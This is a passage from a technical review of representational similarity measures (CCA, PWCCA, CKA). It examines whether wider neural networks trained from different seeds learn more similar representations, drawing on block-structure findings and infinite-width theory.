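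Unweighted CCA and SVCCA gave the same broad pattern, but unweighted CCA did not show that the networks trained on true labels became more similar again in their last two layers.

The output layer, called the softmax, gives a probability for each class. On training images, the outputs of the networks within each group agreed almost perfectly because the networks had all fitted the same labels. On test images, the networks trained on true labels still gave similar outputs, but the memorizing networks did not. High agreement on training images can therefore come from fitting the same labels, and may be little evidence of how the networks produce their outputs.

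The learning-rate experiment used 200 networks that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had trained on CIFAR-10 for *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. The networks had the same architecture but differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data and their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. The researchers had varied the learning rate so that some networks would generalize better than others.

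PWCCA distances between the eighth layers of these networks revealed five clusters, one of them very unlike the other four. The clusters corresponded to the learning rates, although all the networks had reached a similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy. They also almost perfectly matched the clusters that researchers in the earlier study had found by switching off filters one after another and recording how quickly accuracy fell. So networks that PWCCA groups together also respond similarly to losing filters, which is some evidence that the distance reflects how the networks work. But the learning rate may have caused both groupings, so they don't independently confirm each other.

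These clusters also raise a question about the width experiment, for which Morcos and colleagues list a single default learning rate of 0.001. The best learning rate for a network with 128 filters in its last layer may not be the best for one with 3,584, so part of the fall in distance could reflect how well the rate suited each width. Testing several learning rates at each width would help settle this.

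### A sample of 128 filters

The size of a layer itself affects its canonical correlations, partly because larger layers correlate more by chance. To control for this, Morcos and colleagues compared a random subset of 128 filters from the final layer of every network. These filters make up the whole layer at factor 0.25, but only 3.6 percent of it at factor 7. The width result therefore applies only to the final layer, and in the widest networks it is based on a small sample of that layer.

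They argued that this sampling should, if anything, make wide networks look less alike than they are. As an extreme case, suppose two layers contain the same 3,584 uncorrelated filters in different orders, so their true similarity is 1. Random samples of 128 filters from each would share 128 × 128 / 3,584 filters on average, or between four and five. The mean canonical correlation would then be about 0.04, ignoring chance agreement. Two such layers with 128 filters each would score 1, because the samples would include every filter. The measured distance fell with width despite this bias, so on this argument the true trend would be steeper.

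Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) give theoretical support for this in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. They were studying brain recordings, which capture only a small share of the neurons in a region. When they compared two representations with a true similarity of 1 using a limited sample of units, both CCA (over the ten leading directions) and CKA came out too low, and the scores fell further as the sample shrank. This happens because the main directions of a small sample differ from those of the full population. Weak directions differ most, while the strongest can stay close to their population values even in small samples.

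How much agreement the sampling hides therefore depends on how a layer distributes its activity. If all 3,584 filters were combinations of the same 20 directions, the layer would have low rank, meaning that it would use far fewer dimensions than it has units. Almost any 128 of its filters would span all 20 directions, so two layers that shared those directions would get a perfect score from a 3.6 percent sample. Trained layers do seem to tend toward low rank. Raghu and colleagues showed that 25 directions could replace a layer of 512 units. They also compressed several of a network's top layers in succession, in one case to 0.35 of their original size, with hardly any loss of performance.

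In a layer like this, the sampling would do no harm, but it would not hide any additional agreement either. The score could also rise with width because wide layers concentrate their activity in a few directions that all networks share, even if the networks had no more features in common. PWCCA makes this more likely because it gives the strongest directions the most weight. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting the directions that the final layer uses at each width.

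Kang and colleagues also constructed a case in which sampling reverses a ranking. One model shared the three strongest directions of a simulated brain region, while another shared the next three and had the higher true similarity. With only 30 sampled units, the first model scored higher. A small sample can thus give higher scores to networks that share their strongest directions than to networks that are more similar overall.

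One would also expect such concentration in the final layer. Deep networks trained to convergence tend to show neural collapse, in which the last layer gives all training images of a class nearly the same activations. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) proved in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* that this occurs in certain networks with a wide first layer. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a fully collapsed layer's activations vary along at most nine directions after centering. Two networks that each used all nine would span the same subspace, because their activations would depend only on each image's label. They would get a perfect CCA score on the training images even if they recognized the classes in completely different ways.

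Morcos and colleagues measured the width trend on training images, so some of it may be of this kind, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. The widest networks still had a distance of 0.28, well above zero, and the memorizing networks disagreed in their later hidden layers even though they had all fitted the same labels. The proof by Jacot and colleagues assumes at least two linear layers at the end of the network and a penalty on large weights, so it may not apply to the 2018 networks. Repeating the width comparison on test images would be a simple check, since test images revealed that the memorizing networks agreed only superficially at the softmax.

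### Width and accuracy rise together

Wider networks were also more accurate. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues computed the distance on training images alone, so they suggested that it might predict test accuracy without held-out data.

The reviewer who had asked about the weighting was not convinced by this either. Larger networks are both more similar and more accurate, so network size alone could explain the whole correlation that Morcos and colleagues found. The reviewer recommended plotting networks of the same size but different accuracy. The objection is strong because any two quantities that change steadily with width will correlate closely, whether or not one affects the other.

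The width result has the same problem, since wide networks might agree more only because they have learned the task better. The random-label experiment fits this explanation, because networks of equal width agreed more when they had learned something that generalizes. So does the finding in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that models trained on more data were also more similar. But Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the alignment between their networks appeared in the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked.

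If accuracy is responsible, narrow networks that reach the accuracy of wide ones should agree just as much, and widening a network after its accuracy levels off should not increase agreement further. If width itself matters, agreement should keep growing even then. Morcos and colleagues varied only width and let accuracy change with it, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### The lottery-ticket explanation

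Morcos and colleagues had a reason to expect the result. Researchers can often remove up to 90 percent of a trained network's weights with little harm, yet a network that starts out that small usually ends up worse. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin explained this by proposing that a large network contains a small subnetwork whose initial weights happen to suit the task. When trained alone, this "winning ticket" can reach about the same accuracy as the full network in a similar number of steps.

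A wider network contains more subnetworks, so it has a better chance of including a lucky one, or "winning ticket". Morcos and colleagues reasoned that groups of wide networks are therefore more likely to contain the same winning ticket and should converge to more similar solutions. They also noted that their result fits the theory that treats infinitely wide networks as Gaussian processes, which predicts that the distance between networks goes to zero.

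The falling distance is what the lottery-ticket account predicts, but it isn't a direct test. Morcos and colleagues did not look for winning tickets in their 65 networks or check whether those in different networks resembled one another. Even if every wide network relies on a lucky subnetwork, we would need a further argument to show that they all rely on the same one. A wide network might contain several different tickets that all work, and training could favour different ones in different networks, in which case more width would allow more variety.

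The nearest later evidence comes from Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. A winning ticket has two parts, the initial weights and a mask, which records the connections that remain after pruning. The mask normally works badly with any other initialization, and Adnan and colleagues suspected that this was because the units were in the wrong order. They trained two full networks, pruned one to get a mask, and reordered the mask to best match that network's units to the other's. The other network then trained better with the reordered mask than with the original, in ResNet-20s of 1, 4, 8 and 16 times the usual width. The advantage grew as they removed more connections.

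So part of what makes a ticket work carries over between initializations, once the units are in the right order. But the method did not work well from the initial weights, so Adnan and colleagues had to start from weights saved partway into training. They also found that matching improved with width, but they judged this by the loss barrier between the two networks, which Brown and colleagues had seen fall with width even without matching. They did not check whether the second network's own winning ticket would have resembled the borrowed one, as the 2018 explanation requires. The networks trained with reordered masks also differed more in their predictions than networks retrained from a single original ticket.

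## Centered kernel alignment: the width result repeated, and where it fails

The width result of Morcos and colleagues rests on canonical correlations, which stay the same under any invertible linear map of either layer. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score with this property cannot measure similarity once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, and with it again found that wider networks learn more similar representations. But *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) applied CKA to larger networks and found that many layers of very wide ones were highly dissimilar between seeds.

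### Too many units for the number of inputs

Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, each with p units and each of rank n. Rank n means that no input's row of activations is a combination of the other rows, which requires at least n units. Let s be a similarity score that ignores invertible linear maps, so that s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) for every invertible matrix A. Kornblith and colleagues proved that in this case

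s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every representation Z.

The score can't tell X from Y, even if X comes from a trained network and Y is noise.

The proof constructs an invertible linear map from X to Y. Adding p − n rows to X, independent of each other and orthogonal to the existing rows, gives a square invertible matrix X′. Extending Y in the same way gives Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′, whose first n rows are XA = Y. Since multiplying X by A doesn't change the score, replacing X with Y can't change it either.

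The case of two inputs and two units shows why this happens. A linear map can move any two independent points in a plane to any other two, so all such pairs count as the same. With a third input, two representations can count as different, because the first two points already determine the map, and that map may not send the third point to the right place.

Centering the columns lowers the maximum rank to n − 1, so the problem begins at n − 1 units. Any two layers of that rank span the same space, so all the canonical correlations between them are 1. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) has the same problem, because a weighted mean of ones is 1.

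Convolutional layers easily reach this size if every image position counts as a separate unit. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so a layer with 64 channels at full resolution has 65,536 units, more than the 50,000 training images. Morcos and colleagues stayed well below the limit by sampling 128 filters. The problem also arises outside machine learning. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. It left out the CCA-based measures because the scans had so many measurement points relative to the number of photographs that the scores were too high.

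### Comparing inputs instead of units

CKA compares two networks without matching their units. For each network, it builds a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables. In the linear version, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their rows in the activation matrix, so the tables are XXᵀ and YYᵀ. For n inputs, both tables are n by n, whatever the width of the layers. Rotating a layer's activations leaves its table unchanged, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ for any orthogonal matrix Q.

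To compare the tables, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The total equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, which are (apart from a constant factor) the covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Dividing by the corresponding quantities for each network alone gives a score between 0 and 1 that does not depend on overall scale:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

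where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and the columns are centered. Other definitions of similarity between inputs (other kernels) give other versions of CKA. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance. It gave similar results in most experiments, and most later researchers have used the linear version.

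The relation to CCA becomes clear when both measures are written in terms of principal components. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal components of X, each scaled to length 1, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the amounts of variance along them. Let v₁, v₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, … be the same for Y, and let p be the number of units in the narrower layer. Then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p,

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)).

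Both formulas add up the squared overlaps between the two networks' directions. CCA weights every overlap equally, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two directions' variances. If, in both networks, the standard deviation of the activations is ten times as large along one shared direction as along another, the variances differ by a factor of 100 and the CKA weights by a factor of 10,000. The PWCCA weights would differ by a factor of roughly ten.

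The two-unit example from the first section shows how this affects the scores. Network A has two uncorrelated units, x₁ and x₂, of equal variance, and network B varies.

| Units of network B | Mean canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 10(x₁ + x₂) and x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 0.71 |
| x₁ + x₂ and equally strong noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ and noise one tenth as strong | 0.5 | 0.71 |

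In the second row the networks contain exactly the same information, but CKA falls because B's activations vary mostly along one direction and A's do not. In the last row the noise is too weak to affect CKA, and the score is below 1 only because B lacks A's other direction. Unlike PWCCA, CKA gives the same score whichever network comes first, because it uses the variances of both.

CCA and linear CKA are also the two ends of a continuous range. Kornblith and colleagues showed that if CCA is given a penalty on large weights and suitably rescaled, its score approaches linear CKA as the penalty grows. How much the weak directions should count is therefore a matter of degree, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one answer.

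### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for choosing between similarity measures. It compares the layers of two networks that have the same architecture but were trained from different initializations. For each layer of the first network, a good measure should usually give the highest similarity score to the layer at the same depth in the second.

They ran the test on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each had ten layers, and they left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would be right about 11 percent of the time. They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with twelve sublayers, and read the activations at four points within each sublayer. The table gives the share of layers that each measure identified correctly. For the Transformers, it shows the lowest and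 highest of the four results.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

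On the convolutional networks, PWCCA did no better than guessing, and SVCCA (CCA after discarding low-variance directions) did at most slightly better at any cut-off tried. Linear CKA was almost always right, but without the division by each network's own total, it was right for only 22.2 percent of the layers.

The Transformers are an exception. Every measure did far better than chance on them, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. All Transformer layers have the same width, and the researchers compared them on 75,804 tokens. The equal widths and the large number of inputs for CCA probably explain much of the improvement, although the two kinds of network also differ in many other ways.

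These results don't refute the 2018 width experiment. Morcos and colleagues always compared the same layer, in samples of equal size, and did not have to pick it out from other layers. A measure that ranks layers of very different sizes incorrectly can still track agreement between layers of the same size. Ranking the layers correctly also doesn't guarantee that a measure accurately captures how much two networks share. Still, the test gave good reason to repeat the width experiment with CKA.

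### CKA at increasing width

Kornblith and colleagues varied the width of networks with eight convolutional layers, giving every layer in a network the same number of channels. At each width they trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 from different initializations. As the layers got wider, CKA between networks of the same width approached 1. The early layers needed fewer channels than the later layers to come close to their highest agreement.

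Kornblith and colleagues extended the 2018 result, which covered only the final convolutional layer and training images, by finding the trend throughout the network and on test images. But like Morcos and colleagues, they let accuracy change along with width, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Networks were also generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest networks. This suggests that widening a network systematically changes what it learns, in addition to making it more consistent from seed to seed. If narrow networks were only noisy copies of a wide one, they should resemble the wide network more than each other, because each copy would have its own noise.

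Two networks can have a CKA near 1 without agreeing in every direction, because the strongest directions dominate the score. Kornblith and colleagues checked how many directions a pair of networks shared. Multiplying a principal component uᵢ of network A by A's similarity table XXᵀ stretches it by λᵢ without turning it. If B's table YYᵀ stretches uᵢ by a similar amount and hardly turns it, the two networks share that direction. The networks shared only the strongest directions, which were far fewer than the units. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, they shared about 10 directions, and CIFAR-10 has 10 classes.

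That number again suggests that late layers might agree only because they encode the same class labels. But when Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately on the images of each class and averaged the scores, the result was close to CKA on all the images together. Two networks therefore tend to agree on which dogs look alike, as well as on which images show dogs. They did this at only one width, however, so agreement within classes might not grow with width in the same way.

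### Blocks of near-identical layers

Nguyen and colleagues trained residual networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the depth from 14 to 38 layers and the width up to ten times the usual number of channels. They also trained networks of the usual width with more layers, some with 164 or more. For each network, they computed CKA between all pairs of its own layers. In small networks, similarity changed gradually with depth. In very wide or very deep ones, many consecutive layers had almost identical representations. These layers form a bright square on a heatmap, which Nguyen and colleagues called the block structure. It appeared mostly in the last two thirds of the network, and also occurred in networks without residual connections.

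They then compared networks trained from different seeds. In a 38-layer network of the usual width, which had no block, each layer resembled its counterpart in the other networks, and comparing two seeds gave much the same pattern as comparing a network with itself. In a wide network and a deep one, the layers outside the block still showed some similarity across seeds. These networks had a block whatever the seed, but the representations inside it were highly dissimilar from one seed to another.

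The width trend reverses for these layers, so wider networks don't agree more under all conditions, at least as measured by CKA. Kornblith and colleagues may have seen no reversal because their networks, with only eight convolutional layers, were too shallow for a block to form. A lack of residual connections is unlikely to be the reason, since blocks also form without them.

The width at which agreement breaks down depends on the amount of training data. Nguyen and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, trained it on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10 with the same number of images per class, and measured CKA on the full test set. As the training set shrank, blocks appeared in narrower networks. The breakdown therefore seems to depend on a network's size relative to its training data, so the width at which it occurs should rise as the dataset grows.

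The blocks also show that higher accuracy, a possible explanation for the width trend, is not enough on its own to make representations agree. The 38-layer network classified 93.8 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at the usual width and 95.7 percent at ten times that width, yet the wider networks had less similar representations in the layers of the block.

The layers in the block contribute little to the network's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that its accuracy hardly improved from the first layer of the block to the last. They could also remove some of these layers with little effect on the whole network's accuracy. The networks' representations thus differ most in the layers that contribute least. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Nguyen (2021) suggested that each network with a block "picks up a unique mapping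 from the input to the output". Later work suggests a narrower explanation.

### A few images with very large activations

In layers that belong to a block, a single principal component accounts for most of the variance. When this share approaches 1, the other terms in the CKA formula become negligible, and the score reduces to ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², the squared overlap between the two layers' first components. Successive layers pass the first component on almost unchanged, which is why they look identical. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this component before computing CKA, the block nearly disappeared. In networks without a block, removing it made little difference.

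Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this component to a small group of images. Most test images had small values along it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The researchers called these dominant datapoints. They all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, but they had white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed.

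Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the background was responsible by filling each image with the colour of its top left pixel. These plain rectangles produced even larger activations than the original images. Solid blue strongly activated the first network but solid white did not, and the reverse was true of the second network.

The researchers also left the 10 percent most dominant images out of the comparison, and the block vanished in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1 percent was enough. Linear CKA produced the clearest blocks, but blocks found with other kernels also disappeared without the dominant images. The usual estimator of CKA is biased, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses, but Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased one, so bias can't have caused the blocks.

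Two wide networks trained from different seeds may therefore score close to zero because one has very large activations for blue backgrounds and the other for white ones, even if they represent the great majority of images similarly. But removing images only showed what creates a block within one network, and didn't show that two networks agree on the remaining images.

Changes to training provide better evidence on that. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty whenever a layer's first component accounted for more than 20 percent of the layer's variance. This eliminated the blocks and made representations from different seeds more similar. Accuracy did not fall, and on CIFAR-100 the 38-layer network at ten times the usual width improved slightly, from 80.5 to 81.1 percent. Representations also became more similar across seeds when training started from a network already trained on other data,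 or used Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network during training. Wide networks can therefore learn similar representations without losing accuracy, but ordinary training on a small dataset does not always produce this result.

Which images dominate seems to depend partly on chance differences between runs. In a 110-layer network, the first component accounted for most of the variance after about 30 training steps, and the overall pattern of the heatmap hardly changed after epoch 20 of 300. The dominant images kept changing until much later. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to both the initial weights and the batches of images each network was trained on.

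Their work covers large networks trained on relatively small datasets, and they say more research is needed on settings such as language modelling, where datasets are much bigger. If the block depends on network size relative to dataset size, a wide model with enough data might never develop one.

### How far one input can lower the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out mathematically how sensitive linear CKA is to such images. Take a representation X of n inputs and make an exact copy. In the copy, move the activations of one input x̂ a distance c in some direction and leave all the others where they are. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

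(1 / (n − 1)) × (‖x̂‖² / average of ‖x‖²) × √D,

where D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ² is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the layer effectively uses. For a test set of 10,000 images, an input of average length and a D of 100, the limit is about 0.001. The two representations agree perfectly on 9,999 images out of 10,000, and the score is practically zero.

The change need not affect what the network computes. If the next layer's incoming weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift, its units receive the same sums as before. The general version of the theorem covers moving any subset of the inputs, such as moving all the images on one side of a class boundary further away from it. The same linear classifier then separates the classes with the same margin, but CKA still falls. Davari and colleagues also report raising or lowering CKA considerably in experiments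 without much change in what the network did.

The formula describes a limit, and an input only slightly out of place distorts the score much less. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that ordinary CKA scores are unreliable. But the dominant images in wide networks show that activations can become this uneven in normal training, without anyone trying to manipulate the score.

A few inputs can also raise the score. If the same image had enormous activations in both networks, its entry would make up almost all of both similarity tables, and CKA would be close to 1 however much the networks differed on everything else. This is a possible but unlikely explanation for the rise toward 1 in Kornblith and colleagues' experiment, because the dominant images differed from seed to seed in the networks that had them. Recomputing the width curve without the most strongly activating images would show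 whether they caused the rise.

CKA can also miss real differences. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ding and colleagues, who removed the low-variance directions from a layer. The removal hardly changed CKA, even when it made simple classifiers trained on the layer significantly less accurate. So two wide networks could have a CKA close to 1 and still differ in low-variance directions that matter for some tasks.

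### Telling families of networks apart

The layer-matching test is only one way to judge a measure. Wu and colleagues used another on 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet. They grouped the models into families by architecture and by training method, such as convolutional networks trained with labels and Transformers trained without them. A good measure, they reasoned, should give higher scores to two models from the same family than to two from different families. They quantified this as

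d′ = (average within families − average between families) / typical spread of the scores.

| Measure | What it ignores or allows | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | compares tables of distances between inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | rotation and overall scale | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | reordering of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | any linear map | 2.09 |
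| PWCCA | nearly any linear map | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | linear maps, after discarding weak directions | 1.02 |

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, is equivalent to linear CKA with suitable centering, so it is unsurprising that the two nearly tied for first. Among the measures that fit a map from one model to the other, those that allowed more flexible maps separated the families less clearly. The two measures based on CCA came last.

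This agrees with the layer-matching test on convolutional networks, and CCA may simply be a poor measure of similarity. But different families may instead contain much of the same linearly readable information and differ mainly in how strongly they express each part of it, in which case CCA correctly scores them as similar. Wu and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct. Their test scores measures on how well they detect differences between families, so it can't show which measure best captures how much two seeds of one architecture have in common.

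## The limit of infinite width: why agreement should grow

CKA compares two networks by comparing their tables of similarities between inputs. In a wide layer, each entry in such a table is an average over many units, and an average over many independent random quantities varies little. This gives a theoretical reason to expect wide networks to agree, even if they have learned nothing.

### Averaging over random units

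Write φᵢ(x) for the activation of unit i on input x, and N for the width of the layer. The similarity that linear CKA assigns to inputs x and x′, divided by N, is

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′).

The division doesn't affect CKA, which ignores overall scale. In an untrained network with one hidden layer, each unit's incoming weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the N terms of the sum are independent. They share an expected value, K∞(x, x′), which depends on the two inputs, the nonlinear function and the distribution of the weights, but not on the seed. If one unit's contribution has standard deviation σ, the average over N units has standard deviation σ/√N.

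With σ equal to 1, the typical error is 0.1 at 100 units and 0.01 at 10,000. Two seeds have independent errors, so their entries differ by about 0.14 at the smaller width and 0.014 at the larger. A σ near 1 is realistic. For a ReLU unit whose incoming sum is normally distributed with variance 1, the similarity of an input to itself has an expected value of 0.5, and σ is about 1.12. The typical error is about 22 percent of the expected value at 100 units and about 2 percent at 10,000.

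The same argument applies to deeper untrained networks, one layer at a time. Once the first layer's table has settled, it determines the distribution of the sums that enter the second layer, so the second layer's table settles too.

How quickly CKA approaches 1 also depends on how many dimensions the layer uses, because the errors add up over all pairs of inputs. For normally distributed activations, the expected product of the two seeds' tables is ‖K∞‖². Each table's own squared size exceeds this by a fraction (D + 1)/N, where D is the participation ratio of K∞, the estimate of effective dimensions from the previous section. This gives

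CKA ≈ N / (N + D + 1).

| Width N | CKA if D = 10 | CKA if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Networks trained from different seeds learn closely matching representations in a layer only if the layer is wide compared with the number of dimensions it uses. CKA can therefore rise because layers gain units or because their activity concentrates in fewer directions.

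### Agreement before any training

Since none of this involves training, a high CKA between two wide networks is not evidence that they have learned the same features, or any features. The natural baseline is the CKA between untrained networks of the same architecture and width.

Kornblith and colleagues made comparisons of this kind for an 18-layer convolutional network in an appendix. They computed CKA between untrained networks with different initializations, and between untrained and trained networks. In a related experiment, they trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100. The early layers of the two groups were similar, although they had learned to recognize different classes. These layers were much less similar to those of untrained networks.

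Training had evidently moved these networks away from their random starting representations and toward early layers that they shared even across datasets. So the trained networks did not agree merely because their layers still resembled random ones. We would need an untrained baseline at every width to know how much of the rise with width would remain after allowing for the agreement of untrained networks. The 2018 experiment had such a baseline, and most of its width effect came from training.

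### The Gaussian-process argument

Morcos and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for their result besides the lottery-ticket explanation. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any fixed set of inputs are jointly normally distributed. In a very wide network with random weights, the sum entering each unit is approximately a draw from such a process. They argued that if each unit corresponds to a draw, the CCA distance between two networks goes to zero as the number of units increases.

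This is true for a fixed set of inputs, but by the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues it is also true of unrelated networks, once both layers have as many independent units as there are inputs. The argument does not depend on the two layers being drawn from the same process.

An example with three inputs shows that the CCA distance between two networks can be zero even when they represent different inputs as similar. Suppose the units of network A are drawn from a process in which inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9 and input 3 is uncorrelated with both. In the process for network B, inputs 2 and 3 have the correlation of 0.9 and input 1 is uncorrelated with both. This difference between the networks would remain at any width. But after centering, the activations of any unit on the three inputs lie in a two-dimensional space, which two units in each network are enough to span, so the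 CCA distance is zero. CKA would approach about 0.36 as the networks got wider.

The conclusion also requires a fixed set of inputs. If the number of inputs grows with the number of units, the distance may not go to zero, even for two networks that draw from the same process.

The argument that more random units cover more of the space fits the 2018 experiment poorly, and cannot alone explain why the distance between trained networks fell steeply with width. Morcos and colleagues always compared 128 filters from each network, so the number of units in the analysis did not grow with width. The equivalence with Gaussian processes also concerns random weights, yet the distance between untrained networks hardly fell.

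### Lazy training and feature learning

Whether the averaging argument survives training depends on how far the hidden units move. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, explain this with a network whose output is

f(x) = (α/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x),

where aᵢ is the outgoing weight of unit i and α is a constant that the researcher chooses. To fit its training data, the network has to change its output by some fixed amount, say 1.

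With α equal to 1, each unit's activation contributes to the output with a weight of about 1/√N. Changing every unit's activation by 1/√N in the helpful direction is then enough to change the output by about 1, since N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. That is a change of 0.1 per unit at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. At infinite width the activations don't change at all, and the network fits its data with the hidden representations it started with. This is called lazy training. The network becomes a kernel method, meaning that it predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, in this case the neural tangent kernel.

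With α equal to 1/√N, each unit has a weight of about 1/N, and every unit has to change by a fixed amount however wide the layer is. Hidden representations therefore still change at infinite width. Researchers call this scaling the mean-field parameterization or, in an equivalent form that also covers transformers, the maximal update parameterization (μP). The learning rate has to be scaled to match.

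In the lazy limit, networks trained from two different seeds have similar representations after training because their representations were already similar before it. We would therefore expect CKA to rise with width whether or not the networks learn features. Comparing each trained layer with the same layer before training can distinguish the two cases. Kornblith and colleagues found low similarity between trained and untrained networks, which suggests feature learning, at least at the widths they used for that comparison.

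### How learned features can settle too

It is less obvious that networks trained from different seeds should agree when their units do move, because training could amplify small initial differences. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan developed a mean-field theory of deep networks that explains why training need not amplify them.

Training changes a unit's weights according to the activations it receives from the layer below and the error signals from the layers above. Both result from sums over many other units. In the theory, as Vyas and colleagues summarize it, two tables per layer contain all the information that matters. One is the similarity table K, extended to compare activations at different moments of training, and the other is the corresponding table for the error signals.

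Suppose that at infinite width both tables follow a fixed course that doesn't depend on the seed. Each unit's path through training then depends only on its own random starting weights and on the tables. Because the units' starting weights are independent, the units are at every moment independent draws from one common distribution. The tables are averages over these units, and with infinitely many units such averages don't vary with the seed, which is consistent with the starting assumption. The theory looks for a solution in which the tables and the distribution of units each produce the other. The sums entering the units are normally distributed before training, but their distribution can change shape as the units learn.

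The theory predicts equal tables, but it doesn't predict that individual units in two finite networks will match. Each seed draws its own sample of units from the common distribution, and a unit in one network has a close counterpart in the other only if the samples cover the distribution densely. Dense coverage takes far more units than a stable average. If units vary along ten dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest counterpart takes about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many units, while halving the error of an average takes four times as many. This may be why Brown and colleagues saw no rise in unit-by-unit matching over a 32-fold increase in width, although measures that don't depend on the basis rise clearly.

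A similar point applies to the 2018 experiment, which sampled 128 filters from each network. If the final layers of two very wide networks draw their filters from the same distribution, 128 filters from each should differ as much as two disjoint sets of 128 from one network. The distance between seeds would then level off at that value, which is probably above zero. Computing the distance between disjoint samples within one wide network would show how close the measured 0.28 is to that value.

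The theory gives two corrections at finite width. First, the tables vary from seed to seed with a variance proportional to 1/N, so the typical error is proportional to 1/√N, as it was before training. Second, their average over seeds differs from the infinite-width value by an amount proportional to 1/N. Averaging the tables of many narrow networks removes the variation between seeds but not this systematic shift.

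### Networks of realistic width

Vyas and colleagues tested whether networks with μP scaling approach the infinite-width limit at widths people actually train. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million images similar to those in CIFAR-10. They also trained four-layer transformers to fill in missing words in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and a larger GPT-2 model on web text. Most of the training was online, meaning the networks never saw the same example twice. Within each experiment, networks of all widths saw the data in the same order.

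Since nobody can train an infinitely wide network, the researchers used their widest network as a stand-in. They also checked that the difference between networks of successive widths kept shrinking as width increased.

| Task | Width with nearly limiting loss | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | 128 channels | one pass through the data |
| ImageNet | about 512 channels | four passes, with heavily altered images |
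| Wikitext-103 | about 4,000 | one pass through the data |

A transformer's width is the length of the vector that represents each token. Vyas and colleagues point out that the language model GPT-3 has widths of up to 12,288, so all of these values are within the range people use in practice.

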